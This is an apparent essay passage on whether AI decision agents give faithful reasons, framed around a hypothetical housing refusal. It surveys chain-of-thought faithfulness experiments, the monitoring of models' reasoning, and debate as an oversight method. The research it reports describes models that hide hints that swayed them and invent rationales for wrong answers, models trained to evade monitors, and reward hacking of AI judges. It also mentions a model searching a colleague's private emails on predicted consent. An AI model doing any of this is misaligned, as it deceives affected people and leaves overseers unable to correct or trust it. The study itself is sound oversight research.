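In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI's document still consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character. He also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, a model could learn every example and still not know how to weigh considerations that conflict.

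One passage he quotes deals with a problem from the simulated negotiations, where a model searched Chloe's private emails because it predicted that she would consent. In it, OpenAI tells its models to help users reflect, but not to treat a prediction of what a user might decide as a decision the user has made. The passage is about users, but Chloe was an absent colleague.

Mira may be in Chloe's position. Anthropic's constitution distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from third parties whose interests it should only take into account. If the housing office gives the instructions and Mira never talks to the agent, she is a third party. The agent could learn from either document why it should treat her fairly, but the letter would still be her only evidence of whether it had.

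## Do models state the reasons that moved them, and can training make them?

The letter is good evidence only if the reasons in it are the ones that moved the agent. Researchers call this match between stated and actual reasons faithfulness. They can rarely read a model's actual reasons directly from its network, so they usually change one thing in a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's explanation mentions what they changed.

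### Planting a hint

A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint added, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option A.
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the answer in the hint.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint's influence.

If a hint changes 40 out of 100 answers and the model mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases, its faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 60 cases don't count, because the hint had no visible influence to report. Researchers also have to allow for answers that would have changed without the hint, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

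The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

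Lanham and colleagues (2023) truncated, paraphrased and inserted mistakes into Claude models' chains of thought to see whether the answers changed. How much the answers depended on the text varied a great deal between tasks. This method can show whether the reasoning a model wrote affected its answer, whereas Turpin's experiment, which changed the question, can reveal influences the model left out.

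### How often models mention the hint

In 2025 Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems in writing before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time on average, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned them 39% of the time. Some hints looked improper, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, which gave the answer and left the model to decide whether to use it. Claude mentioned hints of this type 41% of the time and R1 19%.

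Chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often made up arguments for the wrong answer. In Anthropic's example, a model answering a medical question about what increases the risk of cancer sees a hint pointing to fish and argues at length that fish increases the risk. A housing agent that had learned a similar shortcut could write Mira an equally thorough letter about missing pages.

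Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge the hints that influence their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 downloadable reasoning models 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced them. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

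These rates are hard to measure. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three automated ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A ten-point difference between two experiments may therefore come from how researchers classified the cases.

Where the models mentioned the hint matters more to Mira. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it, which may be too strong. Final answers are usually shorter and leave out a lot besides hints, and a keyword can appear in the thinking without the model treating the hint as decisive. Still, Mira's letter is a final answer, so if the office kept the agent's chain of thought, an auditor would probably learn more from it than Mira could from her letter.

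How often a model acknowledges an influence also depends on the type of influence. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model may have mentioned the hints that stood out as wrong and used the rest without comment. A postcode is an ordinary line on a form, so an agent might well use it without mentioning it.

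### Does a missing hint discredit the rest of the reasoning?

Suppose the agent compares Mira's file with forty others, considers the frost and her children, and places her among the top three. It then denies her the flat because of her postcode, which its chain of thought doesn't mention. The chain of thought is incomplete, but the comparison still affected her ranking, because without it she might have been thirtieth. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint experiments can overstate unfaithfulness for reasons like this, but still consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

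A model can also copy an answer from a hint without writing out any reasoning, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions didn't require a chain of thought, and suggested that a model might have to write down its true reasoning on harder tasks. An agent that spends days breaking into a computer network probably has to write its plan somewhere.

This reply is reassuring about elaborate schemes but not about simple prejudice. Marking someone down for her postcode takes no more reasoning than copying an answer from a note, so the hint experiment, though perhaps a poor model of elaborate schemes, is a good model of what worries Mira.

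Anthropic also tested whether models would become more faithful if they learned to rely more on their chains of thought. It trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct answers. Faithfulness at first rose by 63% of its starting value on one set of questions and 41% on another, but it levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

### When does the written reasoning affect the answer?

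In September 2026, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, published a more controlled version of Lanham's experiment. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, changed one step so that it was wrong, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the wrong step, openly correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, the results depended heavily on the task:

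| Task | Usual accuracy | Ignored the wrong step | Openly corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model mostly got easy problems right regardless of the text it had supposedly written, but its answers to hard problems depended much more on that text.

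The comparison is flawed because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the school mathematics but statements in the other tasks, so they swapped the two kinds of change. Wrong statements in school mathematics led to wrong answers only 6.5% of the time, while wrong numbers in a harder arithmetic task did so 64.5% of the time. The difficulty of the task evidently mattered far more than the kind of mistake.

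The last column of the table is the most reliable. Two people who checked 500 cases by hand agreed every time on whether a case belonged there. The distinction between ignoring a mistake and correcting it was much less clear, and the results changed a lot when Jia and Mu reworded their instructions to the judge model. They also tested only small models. The one trained for reasoning followed fewer wrong steps overall, so a large modern agent might behave differently from Gemma.

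Jia and Mu argue that when people monitor a model by reading its reasoning, the text carries no signal on easy tasks, and on hard tasks a wrong step takes effect before they can intervene. The first claim goes too far, because someone who notices a mistake in her own notes and silently works around it may still be using the notes, and a text that didn't produce a decision can still contain signs of what did. The second claim depends on how quickly the system acts. A housing office, for example, can give a monitor time to intervene by waiting an hour between the ranking and the letter.

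Their results seem to conflict with Anthropic's. Jia and Mu found that the text mattered more on harder tasks, but Anthropic found that models tended to be less faithful on harder questions. Both can be true, because Jia and Mu tested only whether the text affects the answer, not what led the model to write it. Mira's postcode might make the agent search her file more suspiciously, find the missing page, write about it, and refuse her for that reason. If someone deleted the sentence about the page, the agent would offer her the flat, so the sentence does cause the refusal. But the agent would never have written that sentence about an applicant from another district.

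### Why a chain of thought is not yet an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought doesn't explain a model's output unless someone has checked it by other means. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Replacing any step with its opposite has to change the conclusion. The conclusion has to depend on the stated reasoning and not on an ulterior motive. The explanation has to include every critical cause, though it needn't describe every calculation in the network. The reasoning has to be sound by the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

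Existing models break these conditions in several ways, one of which is rationalising. In one case that Barez and colleagues describe, a model received a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had worked backwards from the hint, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 to get there.

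Sometimes a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning and corrects it without saying so. It might work out the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length, 13, to calculate the perimeter. The final answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps.

A model can also take a shortcut that it doesn't describe. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a rough sum from something like a memorised table with some exact addition. When researchers asked how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

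Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought. About 22% relied on the written reasoning as a true account of how a model works, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. The figures for individual fields are rough because they come from few papers and depend on the classifier's reading of excerpts. Still, the results suggest that many researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation without testing it.

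The soundness condition is a mistake, at least if an explanation is supposed to give the cause of a decision. If the agent refused Mira because of her postcode, saying so is a faithful explanation, however bad the reason. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but they still include it among the conditions they consider jointly necessary. The other three conditions are enough for an explanation, and soundness should be treated as a condition for justification instead.

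The practical advice from Barez and colleagues doesn't depend on this condition. They want researchers to test faithfulness rigorously and report the results whenever a chain of thought serves as an explanation of a model. They would still use chains of thought for communication and monitoring.

### Catching misconduct without a faithful account

Monitoring requires less of the text than explanation does. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Faithfulness is whether the stated reasons match what produced the output, and a system can have either property without the other.

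Suppose the agent always writes an unusually long passage about "local connections" when it has decided a case by postcode. The passage is unfaithful because it leaves out the postcode's influence, but an auditor who has noticed the habit can use it to find those cases. Now suppose another agent accurately describes every influence on its decision in 900 pages of notes per applicant. Its account is faithful, but a busy official might never find the sentence about the postcode.

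*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, recommends monitoring models' written reasoning alongside other safety methods. It argues that monitoring can reveal an intention to misbehave, though it will miss some misconduct, and warns that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may be fragile.

More recent evidence suggests that the warning was justified. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes, both indirect signs that it may be hard to monitor. Models reason better without writing when they learn to predict text better in the first stage of training, and after some changes to their design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models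 can increase their control over the chain of thought. Neither measure is a perfect guide to monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

UK AISI reached a similar conclusion from testing advanced models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) links this to the spread of agents that carry out long tasks with increasing independence. An office that plans to check its agent by reading the chain of thought should therefore not assume that the next version will be as easy to check.

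### Rewarding reasons that predict other decisions

Training can push models toward stating the reasons that moved them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, start from the idea that if someone's stated reasons are the real ones, they should help you predict what she would do in a slightly different case. If Daniel says he refused Mira only because of the missing page, you would expect him to refuse her whatever her postcode.

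Their method turns this into a score. Applied to the housing office, it might work like this:

1. Take an applicant's file and make a second version with a different postcode.
2. Have the agent decide both cases, writing out its reasoning. Suppose it refuses the applicant under the original postcode and accepts her under the new one.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, the original file, the agent's reasoning and its decision. Ask it to predict the decision on the other version.
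4. If the prediction is right, count the reasoning as faithful.

If the agent wrote only about a missing page, the simulator would expect another refusal and get it wrong. If the agent wrote that it ranks people from this district lower, the simulator could predict the acceptance. The score is

F = 1 if g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c, and 0 otherwise

Here x_o is the original case, r_o the model's reasoning, y_o its answer, x_c the altered case, y_c the model's answer to that case, and g the simulator. Hase and Potts also have the simulator predict without seeing r_o, which shows whether the reasoning helped or misled it.

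When reasoning fails the test, the model rewrites it to state the influence openly, and gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that passes. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failures less likely, by reducing this quantity:

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

Plus signs mark faithful reasoning and its answer, minus signs mark unfaithful reasoning and its answer, and p is the probability that the model writes them when given the question x. The first term shrinks as faithful reasoning becomes more likely, and the second as unfaithful reasoning becomes less likely. R weights each example by whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator. Hase and Potts set λ to 0.4, so avoiding unfaithful examples counts for less than imitating faithful ones. The tiny number ε keeps the logarithm finite.

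A lazy model might learn to blame the hint every time. To guard against this, Hase and Potts also reward it for not claiming an influence that wasn't there, and they report results with a measure that punishes false alarms:

G = √(share of influenced cases caught × share of uninfluenced cases cleared)

A monitor that caught 90% of the influenced cases but cleared only 40% of the others would score √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. One that always reported an influence would score zero, because it would catch every influenced case but clear none of the others.

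Hase and Potts trained models on six kinds of hint and tested them on those six and six others. The questions included ethics and law, and each had two possible answers. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the monitor's score rose by about 35 points. Explaining the test to the model, or giving it more time to reason, worked less well. Larger models gained more from the training, though they weren't more faithful before it.

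The simulator's accuracy improved much less, by about 2 points, when the altered cases didn't involve hints. For these, Hase and Potts had a language model vary the cases more widely, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most, or by replacing one kind of mixture with another. These cases are closer to the questions Mira would want answered, such as whether the office would have accepted a letter from her landlord in place of the page.

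Training on hints that argue for an answer also failed to carry over to hints that argue against one. This suggests that the model learned a fairly specific habit of reporting suggestions rather than a general ability to report whatever influences its answers. A postcode that pushes an applicant down the queue arguably resembles a hint against an answer more than a hint for one, so the office would have to train and test the agent on that kind of influence directly.

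### Rewarding reasons that predict the model's own answer

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that doesn't need altered questions, labelled examples or a monitor. They add a final stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a given question, it is

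I(chain; output) = H(output) − H(output | chain)

H(output) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain of thought, and H(output | chain) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading it. Suppose the agent is given the same borderline file many times, and refuses half the time and accepts the rest. Its decision then has one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the decision with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the chain provides about 0.53 bits of information about the decision. If the reasoning is unrelated to the decision, it provides none.

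Bakker and Anwar tested this on three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its chain of thought, another had learned to evade a monitor, and a third had been trained on artificial documents that made its reasoning less revealing. The training made all three easier to monitor. In models that researchers had not altered this way, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer.

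Because penalising bad-looking reasoning can teach a model to conceal it, a reward that involves no monitor has a real advantage.

But text can predict a decision without giving the reason for it. If the agent writes "this application should fail" just before each refusal, and never before an acceptance, a reader can predict every decision without learning that postcodes played a part. "The file is incomplete" would predict refusals just as well if the agent wrote it whenever it had already settled on one. The reward makes the text and the decision agree, which helps a monitor trying to stop a harmful action, but someone asking why she was refused needs to know what caused both.

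Hase and Potts's method is better suited to that question because it changes the possible cause and checks what happens, but somebody has to think of the cause first. The two methods could be used together, one to keep the reasoning tied to the decision and the other to check particular influences that the office has reason to suspect.

### People make up reasons too

Daniel might not know why he refused Mira either. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have affected the choice, nearly everyone said no.

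Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on common beliefs about what causes what, instead of observing their own minds. Most people would consider fabric quality, but not position, a plausible reason for choosing stockings. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 fits this pattern well, since people usually say they add by carrying the one. A model trained on thousands of refusal letters would have plenty of plausible reasons to choose from.

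In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at most about a quarter of the time. Those who missed it often defended a choice they hadn't made, and some praised details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a rather similar test, Jia and Mu replaced a step in their models' reasoning, and on hard problems the models often continued as if the step were their own.

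The human evidence shows that a sincere letter from Daniel would be weak proof of his motives, but that doesn't make a letter from the agent any stronger. It is sensible to look for other evidence about both, as the judges did in the census case when they relied on internal records. This isn't unfair to the agent, because Daniel's letter would need the same check.

These experiments also don't show that people never know their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can be right about the causes of their behaviour, especially when the real cause is obvious. And choosing between two strangers' faces in a laboratory matters much less than deciding which family gets a flat. Daniel may know that he looked for the eviction date and found it missing.

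The office can rerun the agent with a different postcode, whereas a clerk like Daniel would remember the first version of the file. It can also train the agent to report an influence and measure whether the training worked. But one clerk's self-deception affects only the people who come to his desk, while a single model could send the same false reason to every applicant in the country.

### What Mira gains from a faithful reason

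If the office could train the agent to say truthfully whether a postcode affected its decision, Mira would know whether to look for the missing page or hire a lawyer. She could also warn her neighbours, and an official could see what needed changing without waiting for hundreds of refusals to show a pattern.

This helps her only if the faithful account reaches her. Young's results suggest that an influence can appear in a model's private thinking but not in its answer, so the office would have to test the letter as well as the chain of thought behind it.

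Nothing in this training improves the model's reasons. Hase and Potts deliberately take no view on what a model should rely on, and a model trained with their method may defer to a Stanford professor as much as it did before. The housing agent could learn to always report truthfully that it refused someone because of her postcode, and still keep refusing people for that reason.

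## Does a debate before a judge test a justification?

Even if an agent truthfully admits it used Mira's postcode, somebody still has to notice that this is a bad reason. Officials don't have time to study every file, and the model that judged its own arguments in the tournament grew more decisive without judging any better. One proposal is to have a second AI system argue against the first one's case while a judge listens to both.

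Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way for people to train systems more capable than themselves. The game has simple rules:

1. Two AI agents see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things.
4. Only one agent can win, and training makes each of them better at winning.

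After training, the agents can answer questions without debating. The hope is that they will have learned to give answers they could defend.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports now knows enough to choose. The debate follows one line of argument to its end, so the judge doesn't have to weigh every possible argument about Alaska and Bali.

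The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, but an opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. In Mira's case, the agent might argue that her file was incomplete because the last page is missing. A second agent could point out that the upload log lists five pages and the file holds four, and the judge would only have to look at the log.

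### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Suppose the judge is a program that can make only quick checks. Alone, it can solve only easy problems. If an adviser gives it an answer with evidence, it can also settle problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. An opponent who attacks the answer extends its reach further. In a debate of two statements about a question q, Alice can win if

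∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here H is the judge's verdict, and 1 means that Alice wins. The formula means that Alice can make some statement x such that the judge sides with her whatever Bob replies (y). Longer debates can settle harder problems. With enough turns, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it might need an astronomically long time.

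Suppose Alice claims in a debate that there are 78,600 primes below a million, which is slightly too many. The judge can't count them all, so Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,600, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

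The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues describe it as only an analogy. Real debaters face the obfuscated arguments problem, in which Alice may be able to produce a dishonest argument that Bob, though just as capable, has no practical way to refute. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed rules under which the debater with the correct answer can expect to score higher even with limited computing time, but these rules cover only some kinds of problem.

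*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extended such guarantees to more problems in October. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob then either picks one to dispute or shows that her claim is too fragile, meaning that errors in very few sub-claims would overturn it. If he shows that it is too fragile, she loses.

In a version of their example, Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some assumption, and names 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one by picking at random. If she had named only 50, a single error would leave her without a majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

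Bob is less likely to catch the lie if the sub-claims themselves need splitting. If he has a one in four chance of success at each of three levels, he catches it in one debate out of 64. But 200 debates would expose it about 96% of the time, whereas checking everything could mean examining almost a million claims (99 × 99 × 99).

This guarantee holds for each individual claim, whereas an earlier protocol for the same problems worked only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgment as an oracle, a source that just returns a verdict on each question.

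Scanlon's test fits these rules badly. Suppose Alice claims that none of 99 applicants has a decisive objection to the rule about missing pages. A single applicant with such an objection would refute her, so her claim is as fragile as possible. She would lose under any strict limit on fragility, even if she was right. If Bob already knew about Mira's children and the frost, he wouldn't need to search at random, which is a good reason to ask Mira.

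### Do debates help judges?

The early experiments had mixed results. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debates between people helped judges answer questions about a text they couldn't see, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same for debates between language models. But the debaters could quote the hidden text, and the quotations may have helped the judges more than the arguments did. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind ran debates in which nothing was hidden from the judges, who did not consistently do better than when they answered alone.

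In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 92 people on subjects they knew little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements about a subject, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, so a change this large would be unlikely if debate had no effect). Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it.

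Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements. The group's accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, while its average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Mira's letter is more like this adviser than a debate, because nobody contradicts it.

The debate group's gain was modest. They started below chance and ended with 53 right answers, seven more than coin tosses would give on average. Carro and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their further claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, with p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, so they may just have been guessing.

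Models did not benefit as consistently when they acted as judges:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Most of these models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, was right 67.7% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. An office that used such a judge would decide many cases by the order of the arguments.

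### When a critic helps a model judge

Developers would like to use model judges anyway, because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether debate makes model judges' verdicts accurate enough to use as rewards, but does not train a model on them. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

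They tried five pairings of debaters and judges. In three, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. The other judges tended to just summarise the critic's claims. In a sample of correct verdicts from one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, Elasky and colleagues found that it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The same two pairings lacked both a better critic and a judge that checked its claims, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two factors.

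A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference to the verdicts. If that holds for housing decisions, the office could feasibly have a critic review every refusal. It would first have to find out whether the critic is better than the judge at catching bad refusals, and whether the judge opens the file.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went on to train a model by debate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge provides the rewards, and reward hacking is learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. One model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and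 Bob got 0.25.

Without Bob, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. The longer period of reliability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

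Bob's critiques also needed a length limit. In preliminary runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left Bob less room for explanation. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

### Debaters who may not concede

Carro and colleagues forbade their debaters to concede. They also required each debater to keep to one general position, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge and leave the judge with nothing to decide. Irving and colleagues' original game lets both agents open with the same answer but penalises an agent for changing its answer later. For example, an agent that recommends Alaska for a holiday, then switches to Hawaii after hearing the case for Bali, should lose. Irving and colleagues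 admit that this rule is unnatural for human discussion, where people learn from each other, but they are interested in fully trained agents that open with their best answer.

This rule makes sense in a contest, but someone justifying a decision often has to give way. If Mira mentions the frost and Daniel says, "You're right, that matters more than the page," he has answered her better than if he had out-argued her. Hubbs's thief also answers by giving way. A system that learned only from debates like Carro's would get no practice at this.

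*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that allows concessions. Two AI advisers who disagree look for the particular premise or step that divides them. After each turn, either can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model, acting as judge, then gives the final answer. On 620 difficult multiple-choice questions where exactly one adviser started with the right answer, the judges averaged 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% after a debate in which neither adviser could switch.

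Always following the better adviser would have given 64.6%, so the discussion did not improve on the stronger model's first answer. In the cases Jiang and colleagues counted, the judge accepted the advisers' consensus 605 times out of 607, including when they had talked each other into the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap. The method assumes both advisers are honest. If the housing agent and its critic shared a prejudice against Mira's district, they would probably agree quickly, and the judge would approve.

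### How debate differs from answering for a decision

Debate resembles justification more closely than a refusal letter does. The debater has to answer objections, and it loses credibility if it changes its story, much as Brandom says speakers do. But the debater is committed to its position only until the debate ends. The same model can take the opposite side in the next case, and during Kenton's training it did so constantly.

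The debaters also address the judge, who is usually not the person the decision affects. If the judge is a supplier's employee who is convinced by the case for refusing Mira a flat, Mira herself still hasn't received a justification. On Forst's view the office has to be able to justify the refusal to her, and convincing the employee is at best evidence that it could. The judge resembles Bovens's forum, but can't give Mira a flat unless the office has agreed to act on the judge's decision.

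Moral disagreements raise a different problem, because these experiments all used questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues explain that politically divisive subjects often have no agreed answer against which to measure a judge's accuracy, so a debate might change people's views without anyone knowing whether those views had become more accurate. Whether two cold children outweigh a missing page may also have no agreed answer. Supporters can reply that debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, and that experiments need known answers only to check the method. But Kenton and colleagues needed the solutions to see that their model was fooling the judge. On a moral question, a debater that had learned to flatter the judge's opinions would look the same as one that had learned to argue well.

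In 2018, Irving and colleagues raised a related doubt about whether a debate could persuade people to give up moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They suggested testing whether longer debates reduce bias on subjects where people's unaided answers tend to be biased. Such a test would be informative about prejudice against a district, which most people accept is a mistake, but less informative where reasonable people disagree about what counts as bias.

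Winning a debate also reveals little about why a system made its decision. In Kenton's experiment, the judge saw only the visible solution, not the private thinking behind it, and was told to judge the final answer rather than the reasoning. That suits mathematics, where the answer is what matters. In the housing office, an agent that cited the missing page to hide that it had decided based on the postcode could win every debate if the critic never mentioned postcodes.

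### Could Mira be the judge?

One reply to the complaint about the judge is to have the people affected judge the debate. Mira could hear one agent defend the refusal and another attack it, and say which convinced her. The person owed the argument would at least hear it. The attacking agent might also raise points she wouldn't have thought of, such as the gap in the upload log.

But she wants the flat, so she has a strong motive to side with the critic, and the family who got it would have the opposite motive. A panel of former applicants would be more impartial. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted participants into groups of three and counted each group's votes, giving more weight to those of confident people. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate before deciding, which made them more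 confident but no more accurate. So the office might do better to collect the panel's votes separately.

A vote still isn't enough for Scanlon's test, because two former applicants who never lost a page could outvote one who did. Judging would also give Mira a smaller role than taking part, because she could only choose between two agents' arguments, and neither agent may know that her landlord has a copy of the notice. She would be better placed attacking the refusal. In the protocol with sub-claims, Bob chooses which part of Alice's case to dispute. Mira could make that choice herself, with an AI assistant to search the records. She would then be exercising the authority to demand an answer that Darwall describes, provided that somebody at the office had to respond.

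### Checking the facts behind a refusal

Debate also looks promising for checking the factual premises of a justification. The office's case against Mira might rest on four claims: the last page is missing, the office asked her for it, nobody else could confirm the eviction date, and the family who got the flat had nowhere to sleep. Each claim is either true or false, so debate could help check it even if people disagree about how much it matters. If the critic finds that nobody phoned the landlord, the third claim fails, and the judge can confirm the critic's finding from the call records without holding any view about justice.

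The office could treat its motives as a factual question too. The judge would ask whether Mira's postcode changed the outcome, rather than whether the refusal was right, and the critic could demand that the office rerun her file with a different postcode. The judge would then rely on the rerun, and the debate would help decide which test to run. The critic would need access to the agent and its records, which a supplier may be reluctant to give to a system designed to find fault with its product.

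Suppose all four claims survive the debate. The page is missing, Mira ignored two requests for it, the landlord won't answer his phone, and the other family was sleeping in a car. Mira may still think a week's delay would have been fairer, and the other family may think a week in a car is too long. The council has to decide between them, and an official has to be able to give Mira the reasons and listen to her reply.

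## How could a failure to justify be detected?

An official who gives Mira the reasons for a refusal may be passing on bad ones without knowing it. A justification can fail in at least six ways, and each needs its own test.

| How the justification fails | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It gives no reason | See whether the same letter would fit applicants in quite different situations | Whether the reason is true, or any good |
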